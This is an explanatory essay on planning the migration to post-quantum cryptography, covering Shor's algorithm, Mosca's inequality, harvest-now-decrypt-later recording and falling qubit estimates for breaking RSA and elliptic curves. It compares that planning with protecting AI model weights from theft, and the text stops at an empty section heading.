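# Post-quantum migration planning as a model for protecting AI model weights from future attackers

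## What quantum computers threaten and why model weights raise a similar question

Post-quantum migration replaces the public-key cryptography now used on the internet with new methods that a quantum computer should not be able to break. No quantum computer can break the old methods yet, but governments and companies have begun replacing them because the work takes years and nobody knows when a capable machine will arrive. They have had to set deadlines for defending against an attack that is not yet possible. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems have a similar problem. One of their most valuable assets is a very large file of numbers, the model weights, and the people who try to steal it in five years will probably have better tools, including AI, than the people trying today.

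### The cryptography in one web connection

When someone opens their bank's website, the browser and the bank's server encrypt everything they send each other with a symmetric cipher, often AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard). A symmetric cipher uses the same key to turn readable text into ciphertext and back again. The key is 128 bits long in AES-128 and 256 bits long in AES-256. An attacker who doesn't have the key must guess it to read the traffic.

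The browser and server both need the key, but they may never have been in contact before, and the browser cannot simply send it because anyone listening on the network would see it. Public-key cryptography solves this problem. Each side has a pair of linked numbers, a private one that it keeps and a public one that it sends out. An ordinary computer cannot feasibly work out the private number from the public one.

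Real systems use enormous numbers, but the principle works with small ones. The browser and server both start from the public numbers 3 and 17. The browser picks a private number, 6, raises 3 to the power 6, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, 15. The server picks 7 and likewise sends 11. The browser then raises 11 to the power 6, and the server raises 15 to the power 7. Both divide by 17 and get the remainder 8, which becomes their shared secret. An eavesdropper who has seen 3, 17, 15 and 11 must work out which power of 3 leaves the remainder 15 when divided by 17 to find the secret. This is called the discrete logarithm problem. Solving it takes seconds with numbers this small, but no ordinary computer could finish at the sizes real systems use.

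This step is called key establishment because two computers use it to agree on a secret key over an open network, and the version above is the Diffie-Hellman method. Its most common modern form, X25519, replaces the remainders with points on an elliptic curve, a type of equation whose solutions have their own rules of addition. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, reports in *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) that X25519 secured almost all connections in 2024.

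Key establishment alone does not prove who the browser is sharing a secret with. An attacker between the browser and the bank could run a separate key exchange with each and pass their messages along. Digital signatures prevent this. A digital signature is a mathematical proof of who issued a message, certificate or piece of software, because only the holder of the private key can produce it and anyone with the public key can check it. The bank's server presents a certificate in which a certification authority, an organisation that browsers trust for this purpose, vouches that a public key belongs to the bank. The server then signs with the matching private key. Most signatures on the web use either ECDSA, which relies on elliptic curves, or RSA, whose public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who can recover the two primes can compute the RSA private key.

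*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla) specifies how these pieces fit together in the protocol behind "https" web addresses. The browser sends its public number in its first message, and the server replies with its own. The two sides can then encrypt what they send. Next, the server sends its certificate and a signature over the whole exchange so far, so that an attacker cannot alter the earlier messages unnoticed. The two sides then derive the keys that protect the web page itself.

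### What Shor's algorithm breaks

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast way for a quantum computer to solve both of the hard problems in this account, factoring and discrete logarithms. He proved in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* that the number of steps grows only as a polynomial in the number of digits. He called the machine hypothetical, since nobody at the time knew how to build one.

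The algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. Take the number 15, choose another number such as 7, and look at the remainders that the powers of 7 leave on division by 15. They run 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7, 4, 13, 1 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. Half of four is two, and 7 squared is 49. The neighbours of 49 are 48 and 50. The first shares the factor 3 with 15 and the second shares the factor 5, which gives the answer. (Some starting numbers fail, in which case one tries another.)

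All of this is easy arithmetic except finding the length of the pattern, which for a real RSA key is astronomically long. A quantum computer can place its memory in a superposition, a combined state that covers a vast range of exponents, and compute the remainders for all of them in one pass. A further operation, the quantum Fourier transform, then cancels out most of the possible readings, and those that remain reveal the length of the pattern. *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?*, an explainer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the machine as sifting through all the potential prime factors simultaneously. This common simplification is slightly misleading, because reading out a superposition yields only one result. The speed comes from the cancellation, which works only for problems with the right kind of pattern.

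Discrete logarithms, including those on elliptic curves, have such a pattern too. *Shor's discrete logarithm quantum algorithm for elliptic curves* (Proos and Zalka, 2008) finds that elliptic curves are the easier target. It estimates that breaking a 160-bit elliptic-curve key would take about 1,000 qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits), while breaking an RSA key of equivalent strength, at 1,024 bits, would take about 2,000. These figures assume ideal, noise-free qubits, which real hardware does not offer. Engineers adopted elliptic curves partly because short keys gave as much security as long RSA keys, but the short keys are a disadvantage against a quantum computer.

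Longer keys offer little protection against quantum computers. Proos and Zalka estimate that the work for both of Shor's algorithms grows roughly as the cube of the key length, so doubling the length multiplies the attacker's work by about eight. By comparison, doubling the length of an elliptic-curve key squares the work required by the best non-quantum methods.

An attacker who breaks the key establishment in the bank connection gets the secret used to derive the AES keys and can read a recorded session, even years later. An attacker who breaks the signatures can pose as the bank, but only live, so a signature forged in 2040 can't affect a connection that closed in 2026. Cloudflare therefore treats the move to post-quantum cryptography as two separate migrations, with key establishment more urgent and signatures more difficult.

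### Why AES-256 is largely unaffected

AES has no known pattern that Shor's algorithm could exploit. The best general quantum attack on it is Grover's algorithm, which speeds up brute-force guessing. Where an ordinary computer might have to try N keys, Grover's algorithm needs about √N steps. In theory, this cuts a search through 2¹²⁸ keys to 2⁶⁴ steps, which is why many people believe that quantum computers halve the strength of a symmetric key.

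In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, Valsorda, a cryptographer and open-source maintainer, explains why the belief is wrong in practice. The steps of Grover's algorithm have to run one after another, and splitting the search among many machines loses much of the advantage. With ordinary guessing, 65,536 computers finish 65,536 times sooner than one, but with Grover's algorithm the same number of quantum computers finish only 256 times sooner, because the speedup grows with the square root of the number of machines. Even if the attacker had very fast quantum hardware that ran for ten years without a fault, Valsorda calculates that breaking one AES-128 key would take about 140 trillion quantum processors working in parallel, each with 724 error-corrected qubits. By the same formula, breaking an AES-256 key would take 2¹²⁸ times as many processors.

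Valsorda also compares the AES-128 attack with a recent estimate for Shor's algorithm, which would break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in some 70 million operations, or a matter of minutes. The AES-128 attack would take about 4 × 10²³ times as much computation. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, since one includes the size of the machine and the other does not, but a correction of a few thousandfold would hardly change a gap of that size.

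*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), a draft that Moody and colleagues made final in October 2026, reaches the same practical conclusion, that NIST does not expect the migration to require a move away from its symmetric standards. The word "largely" is still needed for two reasons. Someone could find a flaw in AES itself, with or without a quantum computer. AES also protects a connection only as well as the step that produced its key, so an attacker who can break X25519 does not need to break AES.

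### Post-quantum cryptography

A cryptographically relevant quantum computer is one large and reliable enough to break the public-key cryptography now in use. Today's machines are far from that. According to Cloudflare, the largest number anyone has factored on a quantum computer without cheating is 15.

Post-quantum cryptography is public-key cryptography designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It is mostly software and runs on ordinary computers, including phones and laptops. It is easily confused with quantum cryptography, which uses quantum physics to protect messages and needs special equipment.

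NIST invited proposals from cryptographers worldwide in 2016, gave them years to attack each other's designs, and published its first three standards in August 2024. The two main ones are ML-KEM, for key establishment, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Both rely on the difficulty of problems about structured lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points. In hundreds of dimensions, finding the grid point nearest to a given position, for example, is very hard without a secret description of the grid. The third standard, SLH-DSA, produces signatures by an unrelated method, so users have an alternative if lattices turn out to be weak. In the bank connection, ML-KEM would replace X25519, and ML-DSA would replace RSA or ECDSA. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography (PQC)* lists the same two replacements and keeps the symmetric cipher.

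Nobody has proved that lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. Confidence that they are hard comes from decades of failed attempts to solve them, and it could change. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently published new quantum algorithms for the kind of lattice involved, but that these do not break the standards. The older methods also face dangers other than quantum computers. *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (Latacora, 2026) relays a warning from US agencies that AI labs have found weaknesses in cryptography in use today.

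### What a thief gets with a model's weights

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model and store everything it can do. A developer starts with a design, called the architecture, that fixes how the numbers will combine, and then repeatedly adjusts the numbers using a huge body of data until the model performs well.

The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government for a study of how to protect weights. The study focused on weights because they are the result of all the investment that went into the model. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A rival who wants to rebuild such a model needs the data, the computing power and the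 training methods. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture and enough hardware to run the model. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and the thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

The thief can also use the model without its developer's safeguards. Customers normally use an advanced model through the developer's servers, where the developer can screen requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. These controls don't apply to a stolen copy run elsewhere. The developer may also have trained the model to refuse certain requests, but someone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing. RAND concludes that using a stolen model "without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible".

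A company can change a stolen password or patch faulty software, but it cannot recall or disable a stolen model. The thief can keep running the model, make more copies or post it publicly, after which guarding the original no longer achieves anything. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Recorded internet traffic is similar, because the sender cannot strengthen the encryption on a copy that someone else already has.

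Encryption helps protect weights in storage and in transit, but a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model. RAND notes that commercial use requires models to be available online around the clock, which limits how far a company can isolate them. An attacker is therefore more likely to target the people, software and machines with legitimate access than to break a cipher. To make weights more secure, a company has to rebuild much of how it works rather than replace a single component.

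### Starting before the attacker exists

Defences are slow to build in both fields. According to NIST's explainer, fully integrating a new algorithm into information systems takes 10 to 20 years after it is standardised, partly because companies must first build it into their products and customers must then buy and install them. Andrew Regenscheid, a mathematician at NIST, says in the institute's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk* that an organisation that waits until a quantum computer can crack the codes will have no time to change them before the damage begins. RAND similarly argues that if AI advances rapidly over the next few years, securing weights adequately will require investments that start today and go well beyond what companies seem likely to make on their own, especially to defend against the most capable states, the top of RAND's five tiers of attacker.

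A migration plan has to specify how early to start, for which systems and at what cost. Starting too soon also costs money and leads to work that has to be redone later. Cryptographers have a simple rule for timing, Mosca's inequality, which compares the time a secret must last plus the time the replacement will take with the likely time until an attack. All three quantities seem to have counterparts for model weights: how long a model stays worth stealing, how many years a secure data centre takes to build, and how long it will be before attackers can defeat the current protection.

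The two problems may be less alike than they look. Cryptographers are preparing for one kind of machine that could run an algorithm known since 1994, and they already have finished standards to install, such as ML-KEM. AI companies face attackers who improve gradually and can choose among many methods of attack, and they have no equivalent standard to adopt. It is unclear whether one method of setting deadlines can work for both problems or depends on features that only the quantum problem has.

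## Mosca's inequality and the recording of encrypted data for later

A common rule for deciding when to start a post-quantum migration comes from Michele Mosca, a quantum-computing researcher at the University of Waterloo in Canada. He presented it at a workshop in 2013, three years before NIST invited proposals for new standards. Mosca argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015) that organisations have to replace vulnerable cryptography before large quantum computers exist, and that systems meant to keep secrets for a long time have to move even sooner. Mosca's slides *The quantum threat to cryptography* (2016) reduce the argument to three lengths of time:

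- Shelf life (x) is how long a secret must stay secret.
- Migration time (y) is how long it takes to put the new protection fully in place.
- Time to attack (z) is how long until an attacker can defeat the present protection.

Mosca advises worrying if x + y > z. His definition of z covers a large quantum computer or "any other relevant advance", so the inequality also applies if someone finds a way to break the encryption using ordinary computers.

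### The exposure window

The shelf life matters because an attacker can record encrypted data today and read it once a way to break the encryption exists. This tactic is called "harvest now, decrypt later".

Suppose a manufacturer sends product designs from one factory to another, and each design must stay secret for ten years (x = 10). The manufacturer needs five years to replace the key establishment in all its systems (y = 5). An attacker who has been recording the link for years will get a quantum computer in eight years (z = 8). Year 0 is now, and year −1 was last year.

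A design sent in year t has to stay secret until year t + x, and the attacker can read it from year z. The secret comes out too early if t + x > z, or t > z − x. Designs sent after year y are safe because the new protection is in place by then. The exposure window therefore runs from z − x to y and lasts x + y − z years. For the manufacturer, it runs from year −2 to year 5 and lasts seven years, two of which have already passed. When x + y is smaller than z, the length is negative and there is no window, which is why Mosca's inequality works as a test.

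| Design sent in year | Must stay secret until year | Attacker can read it from year | Years of secrecy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 7 | 8 | none |
| −2 | 8 | 8 | none |
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| just before 5 | 15 | 8 | 7 |

The manufacturer cannot protect the designs it sent in the past two years, because the attacker already holds them. To avoid any exposure, it would have had to start migrating seven years ago and finish two years ago. It can still shorten the five years of migration ahead. Finishing in four years instead would protect the designs sent in the fifth year, which would otherwise lose the most secrecy.

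Mosca describes y as the part of the equation organisations have some control over, and recommends assessing all three quantities separately for different kinds of information. The manufacturer might send designs over one link and weekly stock figures over another. If it upgrades the design link within a year and leaves the other until year 5, the window for designs shrinks from seven years to three. The stock figures have no window, because they are worthless long before year 8.

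Some real shelf lives are much longer than ten years. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues, 2026) uses 25 to 50 years for healthcare records, more than 25 for classified communications and more than seven for financial audits. With y = 5 and z = 8, the window for a medical record that must stay private for 25 years is 22 years long, with 17 of them in the past.

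### Signatures and keys that nobody can replace

A forged signature can't affect a connection that has already closed, so shelf life doesn't matter for signatures, and the test becomes y > z. If the manufacturer also needs five years to replace its signatures, it finishes with three years to spare, although its designs are already exposed.

Failing this test has worse consequences. Mosca predicts in his slides that if y > z, systems will "collapse in z years with no quick fix". An attacker could then impersonate websites and sign malicious software updates while the organisation was still replacing its keys. Global Risk Institute's *A quantum of prevention for our cyber-security* contrasts this with more familiar failures. A company can dismiss a corrupt insider, remove malware or patch a bug once it finds the problem, but a replacement for broken cryptography generally takes years to develop.

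Many devices check the maker's signature before they install new software. Some are an important exception to the signature test because they store the public key for this check in memory that nobody can change after the device leaves the factory. This stops a thief from swapping in a different key, but it also means the maker can't replace the key if an attacker uses a quantum computer to recover the matching private key. The attacker could then sign software that every such device would accept.

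For these devices the service life takes the place of x. Suppose an electricity meter stays in use for 15 years and its maker needs five years to start shipping meters with a post-quantum key. If the attack arrives in year 8, all the meters sold over the twelve years from year −7 to year 5 are at risk. The maker can at least replace them, but doing so on that scale is expensive. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that some protections stay embedded in equipment for its entire operational life (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The agency thinks some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

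### Planning with an uncertain date

The manufacturer in the example knew that the attack would come in year 8. Real planners don't know z, and many put a single best guess into the formula, which can give badly wrong advice. Such guesses are fragile. *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World* (2015) withdrew its author's earlier prediction that practical quantum computers were 30 to 40 years away, because the NSA was acting as if they would come much sooner.

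It is better to treat z as a range of dates with a probability attached to each. The last secret sent under the old protection then has a probability of exposure, equal to the chance that the attack arrives before x + y years have passed. In 2015, for example, Mosca put the chance of a machine that could break 2048-bit RSA at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. On those figures, an organisation whose x and y added up to 11 years had a one-in-seven chance of exposing its last secrets, and one whose x and y added up to 16 years had an even chance. (No such machine has appeared by December 2026, which a forecast of one in seven easily allows for.)

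An invented example shows how much the early dates matter. Suppose the manufacturer still has x = 10 and y = 5, but the machine has a 90% chance of arriving in year 25 and a 10% chance of arriving in year 8. Under the single-number test, which uses the most likely date of 25 years, the manufacturer can wait ten years before it starts, because x + y is 15. The weighted average of the two dates, about 23 years, also leaves it time to wait.

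If the machine does arrive in year 25, waiting does no harm, because migration finishes in year 15 and every design sent before then has lost its value by year 25. If it arrives in year 8, a manufacturer that started at once has finished in year 5, and its window lasts the seven years worked out above. A manufacturer that waited, and starts as soon as it hears the news, finishes in year 13, so its window lasts 15 years and eight more years of designs are exposed.

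Suppose each extra year of exposed designs costs the manufacturer $50 million, and starting now costs $20 million more than starting in ten years because of interest and redone work. Starting now avoids a 10% chance of losing $400 million, an expected loss of $40 million, so the manufacturer should start now even though this will probably turn out to have been early. The break-even probability is 5%. This assumes the manufacturer learns of the machine when it is built. An intelligence service that had one would have good reason to keep it secret, and the manufacturer would then keep waiting until year 10.

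*GAUGE* (2026), a mathematical framework for measuring cryptographic security, treats the general version of this problem as one of optimal stopping, in which a planner repeatedly chooses between acting and waiting for more information. Its solution is a threshold: start once the probability of arrival is high enough, given the cost of migration and the lifetime of the data. Mosca's inequality is the special case in which the arrival date is certain. (*GAUGE* swaps two of Mosca's letters, so that X is the migration time and Y the lifetime of the data.)

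Anyone who publishes a deadline accepts some chance of an early attack, whether or not they say so. Suppose a government bans quantum-vulnerable encryption from the start of 2035. If a message sent the day before must stay secret for one year, it is safe as long as no quantum computer can break the encryption before 2036. If it must stay secret for 25 years, that date becomes 2060. *GAUGE* concludes that a 2035 deadline is defensible for short-lived data but gives long-lived data too little protection.

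### Evidence that states are recording traffic

An attacker can obtain the data in the window only if somebody recorded it. Woollacott (2026) reports in *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats* that security agencies treat such recording as a leading concern. The NSA went further in December 2026 and said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. In reporting the announcement, Sabin names no adversary and describes no particular case, so the public has to rely on the agency's word. The NSA is in a good position to know, since it intercepts foreign communications itself.

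US law on what the NSA itself may keep is better documented. Marshall Erwin's *The Latest Rules on How Long NSA Can Keep Americans’ Encrypted Data*, published by Just Security, examines a law that Congress passed in December 2014. The law requires agencies to delete communications to or from Americans after five years if they collected them incidentally, meaning that the American was not the target, but it makes an exception for encrypted communications. Erwin traces the wording to older NSA procedures, declassified in 2013, which let the agency keep encrypted material for as long as it is "subject to, or of use in, cryptanalysis". The procedures also cover material likely to become relevant to a future intelligence requirement.

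Erwin thinks the breadth is deliberate. An agency can't search encrypted email for a suspect's address, so it has a reason to collect whole categories of traffic, such as all email encrypted with a particular program, and look for its targets later. He admits that the rules don't prove the NSA does this, but they do show that somebody wanted it to have the authority. Princeton CITP's *Is the NSA keeping your encrypted traffic forever?* adds that, according to earlier disclosures, the agency could already read significant quantities of encrypted traffic from the web, mobile networks and companies' private links. That success gives it a practical reason to keep what it can't yet read.

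None of this proves that a state is storing a particular archive to decrypt with a quantum computer. Direct proof would be hard to get, because passively tapping a fibre-optic cable sets off no alarms and leaves no trace, as Blanco-Romero and colleagues point out. A foreign ministry should probably assume that someone is recording its traffic. A small retailer has much less reason to, and will probably never suffer the loss that the inequality describes.

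### What recording and decrypting would cost

Storage is a weak obstacle to recording encrypted traffic. Well-encrypted data looks random, so an attacker cannot compress it, and must also keep each connection's opening messages byte for byte to derive the keys later. Blanco-Romero and colleagues took this into account when they estimated the cost of storing a share of the 8.8 billion terabytes that broadband users send and receive each year. At commercial cloud prices, storing 1% of a year's traffic costs about $1.1 billion annually, and storing all of it about $107 billion. Because the recordings accumulate, storing 1% of each year's traffic over a decade would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion.

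A state could pay much less. Magnetic tape costs about $5.25 per terabyte and can last more than 50 years in storage, so the tape for 1% of a year's traffic would be a one-time cost of under $500 million. These figures exclude the cost of getting access to the traffic, which may be large. Some states can shift that cost to internet providers by law, as Russia has done.

An attacker doesn't need to store 1% of all traffic either. When a browser connects to a website, it normally sends the site's name unencrypted, and the destination's network address is also visible. The attacker can therefore keep traffic to a hospital or a ministry and discard streamed films. A newer feature, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the site's name, but it helps only if many sites share the same address, because otherwise the address identifies the site.

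The same researchers checked that the rest of the attack works by recording test connections in four widely used configurations of internet protocols. They had no quantum computer, so they modified the software to log the private numbers that a quantum computer would recover. Using only the recordings and those numbers, they rebuilt the session keys and decrypted the traffic in every configuration. The quantum computation is therefore the uncertain part of the attack, and the resources it requires depend on how the connection established its keys.

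In an older method that the current version of TLS no longer allows, the browser encrypts a secret directly with the server's long-term RSA key. An attacker who recovers that key can read every session that used it. Modern connections use a fresh key exchange each time, so the attacker has to run Shor's algorithm again for each session. Defenders can increase the attacker's work further by repeating the exchange during a session. When researchers set SSH, a protocol for controlling remote machines, to renegotiate keys at the highest frequency they tested, decrypting a five-megabyte transfer would have taken 37 quantum computations instead of one. If each took an hour, decryption would take 37 hours. Repeating the exchange adds almost no overhead for the defender, but it doesn't protect a password sent at the start of the session, since one computation is enough to reach it.

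Blanco-Romero and colleagues criticise Mosca's inequality for treating data as either vulnerable or safe and ignoring what the attacker must spend. The criticism is fair. The first quantum computers able to break encryption will probably be scarce, and their owners will use them on the most valuable recordings first, so z, the time until the encryption can be broken, is effectively longer for a shopping order than for a diplomatic cable. The criticism also applies to their own study's claim that data captured today is guaranteed to be compromised if its shelf life is long enough, because under their cost model much of an archive might never be worth decrypting.

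### The sceptics' case

*Why Quantum Cryptanalysis is Bollocks* makes the best-known case that the whole threat is overstated. It is a long and very rude set of slides by Peter Gutmann, a security researcher at the University of Auckland, who first posted it as a draft in July 2024. He calls "harvest now, decrypt later" a "bogeyman".

Gutmann's main evidence is the record of quantum factoring. Experimenters factored 15 in 2001 and 21 in 2012, and failed with 35 in 2019. Even the successes relied on knowing the answer in advance. Gutmann counts no genuine results and concludes that the field is making no progress. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2025) replied that the same reasoning 70 years ago would have ruled out landing on the Moon. *Bollocks* (2025), a blog post in answer to Gutmann, accepts that he is technically right about the current state of factoring but disputes his conclusion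 about progress. Mosca had said in 2016 that factoring demonstrations did not worry him unless they marked real steps towards machines that can correct their own errors. If factoring records are a poor measure of progress, they justify neither much alarm nor Gutmann's confidence.

Gutmann also argues that decryption would be too slow to matter. He cites a German government estimate that recovering one 2048-bit RSA key would take 100 days and €4 million in electricity, and compares this with some seven trillion encrypted web connections a year. At that speed, one machine would open three or four modern sessions a year. But an intelligence service would want only a tiny fraction of those connections, and one key might open years of recorded traffic that used the older RSA method. Gutmann says that the elliptic curves used in most modern connections make the attacker's task harder, but Proos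 and Zalka found that they are easier to break than RSA. If each key took an hour, one machine could open more than 8,000 sessions a year.

His next objection is that hardly any of today's traffic will be interesting in 30 years. He lists shopping orders, bank statements and share trades, and suggests that much of it won't be interesting next week. He is right about most traffic, and the inequality already allows for this. When x is close to zero, there is a window only if migration finishes after the attack arrives. The objection fails for medical records and state secrets. *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World* concedes that the NSA, unlike most companies and individuals, routinely handles information it wants to keep secret for decades, but recommends that everyone follow the agency's lead.

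Gutmann is most persuasive about priorities. Attackers mostly get in through ordinary software flaws, and the lists of common flaws have barely changed in twenty years. Replacing cryptography takes engineers' time away from fixing those flaws, and it adds complexity and new bugs. *Bollocks* strongly agrees, and says that the weakness of today's public-key methods is not a high priority for corporate security chiefs. The manufacturer in the earlier example therefore needs to do more than compare the cost of starting now with the expected loss from waiting. If $20 million spent on patching and access controls would prevent more than $40 million of losses, and the company can't afford both that and the migration, it should fund the patching and access controls first.

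Some experts who share Gutmann's doubts still want to replace part of the cryptography. Stephen Farrell (2024), replying on the mailing list where Gutmann posted his draft, mostly agreed with him and thought the damage very unlikely. But because the damage could be so great, Farrell considered it worth upgrading key establishment to a hybrid of an old method and a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. He wished people would relax about signatures. Phillip Hallam-Baker (2024), in the same discussion, expected anyone who bets on quantum computers to lose their money, but put the chance of success at 1% or more.

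At exactly 1%, the manufacturer should wait, because starting now would cost an extra $20 million and save only $4 million on average. If each extra year of exposed data cost $500 million instead of $50 million, starting now would save $40 million on average, and even a planner as doubtful as Hallam-Baker should start.

The hybrid also addresses Gutmann's last worry, that the new methods are unproven. He notes that attackers have already broken nearly half of the candidates submitted to NIST, and that engineers may have to replace the new methods too. For a similar reason, Mosca suggested in 2016 that organisations combine post-quantum methods with elliptic curves. If someone later breaks the lattice-based half on an ordinary computer, the elliptic-curve half still protects the recorded traffic until a quantum computer can break it.

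## Estimating when a quantum computer could break encryption

An organisation knows roughly how long its secrets must last and has some control over how long its migration takes, but it has to rely on forecasts for the time to attack, z. Forecasters first calculate how large a quantum computer must be to run Shor's algorithm on a real key, and then judge when somebody will build a machine of that size. The date is much less certain than the required size, which can now be calculated fairly precisely, although the estimates keep falling.

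### Physical and logical qubits

A quantum computer is built from physical qubits, and operations on them often go wrong. Most of the estimates below assume an error in about one operation in a thousand. Breaking an RSA key takes billions of operations, so a machine with no protection against errors would fail almost at once.

Quantum error correction protects a qubit's state by spreading it over many physical qubits, which together form a logical qubit. An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing several copies and taking a majority vote, but an unknown quantum state can't be copied, and reading a qubit destroys its superposition. Quantum error correction instead repeatedly checks whether small groups of the physical qubits are still consistent. These checks show where something went wrong without revealing anything about the state itself.

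The most common scheme, the surface code, arranges physical qubits in a square patch where each one interacts only with its nearest neighbours. A wider patch is less prone to errors, provided the physical qubits are reliable enough. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, Gidney (2025), a researcher at Google, calculated the width that an attack on RSA-2048 would need. Each run of the attack maintains about 1,600 logical qubits for 12 hours and checks them a million times a second, which creates about 7 × 10¹³ opportunities for an error. For a 93% chance of finishing a run without one, the risk at each opportunity must be only one in 10¹⁵. Gidney projects that a patch of width 25, which uses 1,352 physical qubits, would achieve this.

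### The falling cost of breaking RSA-2048

Most forecasts use 2,048-bit RSA keys as the benchmark because much widely used software defaults to them. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimates that breaking one would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. This assumes a flat grid of superconducting qubits, an error rate of 0.1% per operation and a round of error checks every microsecond. The paper lists much higher earlier estimates, including 6.5 billion qubits for 410 days (2009) and a billion qubits for about a day (2012). Gidney and Ekerå warn that their own figures are ballpark numbers and shouldn't be treated as exact predictions.

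In 2025 Gidney kept the same hardware assumptions and, through better methods alone, lowered the estimate to less than a million qubits running for less than a week. The detailed calculation comes to just under 900,000 qubits and five days, which Gidney rounded up for safety.

The most important of these was a new way of doing the arithmetic. Shor's algorithm has to raise a number to a huge power and take the remainder. The 2019 design held the 2,048-bit values in full, which took just over 6,000 logical qubits. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a way to do the calculation in small pieces. In Gidney's version, the computer works with one 21-bit prime at a time and adds each result to a 33-bit running total. The total is approximate, but accurate enough for the algorithm to find the repeating pattern. This cuts the requirement to about 1,400 logical qubits.

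The drawback was extra computation, which researchers measure in Toffoli gates. These operations flip one qubit only if two others are both 1, and they are especially resource-intensive with error correction. The 2019 design used about 3 billion, while the method of Chevignard and colleagues used 2 trillion. Gidney reduced that to 6.5 billion, packed idle logical qubits more densely, at 430 physical qubits each instead of 1,352, and adopted a less resource-intensive way to prepare the special quantum states that Toffoli gates use up.

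The new design uses about a twentieth as many qubits as the 2019 design and runs about 15 times as long. Multiplying qubits by days gives 5.9 million for the old design and about 4.5 million for the new one, so most of the reduction in qubits came from accepting a slower attack. This tradeoff favors attackers, because an intelligence service that wants one valuable RSA key can wait a week but cannot easily build a machine 20 times larger.

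The 2026 estimates are lower still and rely on different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) proposes replacing the surface code with codes that fit many logical qubits into one block, so that the machine would need about 100,000 physical qubits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) objects that each qubit must connect to ten others, some far away, that nobody has simulated the codes extensively, and that the attack would take nearly a month. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) also predicts that the denser codes would add substantial delays, and argues for a balanced machine with several hundred thousand qubits.

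*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives the lowest estimate, 22,593 qubits running for just over three days. Cat qubits are superconducting qubits designed so that one of the two basic kinds of error almost never happens, which leaves much less to correct. The paper also finds that about 611,000 cat qubits could finish the computation in 1.25 hours.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware |
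|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, links to nearest neighbours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week | Same as 2019 |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, 2026 | RSA-2048 | about 100,000 | nearly a month | Ten links per qubit, some long |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits |
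| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | at most 30,000 | 1 hour | Cat qubits |

A cat qubit and a qubit in Gidney's grid are different devices, and one may be much harder to build in quantity, so the almost thousandfold fall in the table's qubit counts over seven years is not a like-for-like comparison. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* therefore compares only estimates with similar hardware assumptions, which fell from about a billion qubits in 2012 to less than a million in 2025. Gidney saw no way to cut the number by another factor of ten without changing those assumptions. The 2026 estimates are consistent with his view, because all of them changed the assumptions.

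### Elliptic curves as the easier target

RSA-2048 may be the wrong benchmark. Shaw argues in *Q Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface* that 256-bit elliptic curves will become vulnerable much earlier than RSA-2048. Until recently, almost all web connections used curves of about this size for key establishment, so the secrecy of recorded traffic depends on them.

The published numbers support Shaw. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (March 2026) estimates that breaking the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses would take 1,425 logical qubits and about 64 million Toffoli gates, or 1,175 logical qubits and about 81 million gates. Gidney's attack on RSA-2048 needs a machine of similar size but about a hundred times as many gates. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) rates a 256-bit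 curve as secure as 3,072-bit RSA against ordinary computers. By Gidney's figures, breaking RSA of that length with a quantum computer would take about 300 times as many gates as breaking the curve.

The computation needed for the elliptic-curve attack has fallen faster than for the RSA attack. Gidney and Ekerå list a 2017 design that needed 130 billion gates. A 2026 paper from Initio Intelligence, cited in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026), describes one that needs 25 to 28 million. None of this roughly 5,000-fold reduction in nine years depended on better hardware. An organisation that bases its deadline on RSA-2048 while its traffic relies on elliptic curves may be using too large a value for z.

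### Progress in hardware and the missing factorisations

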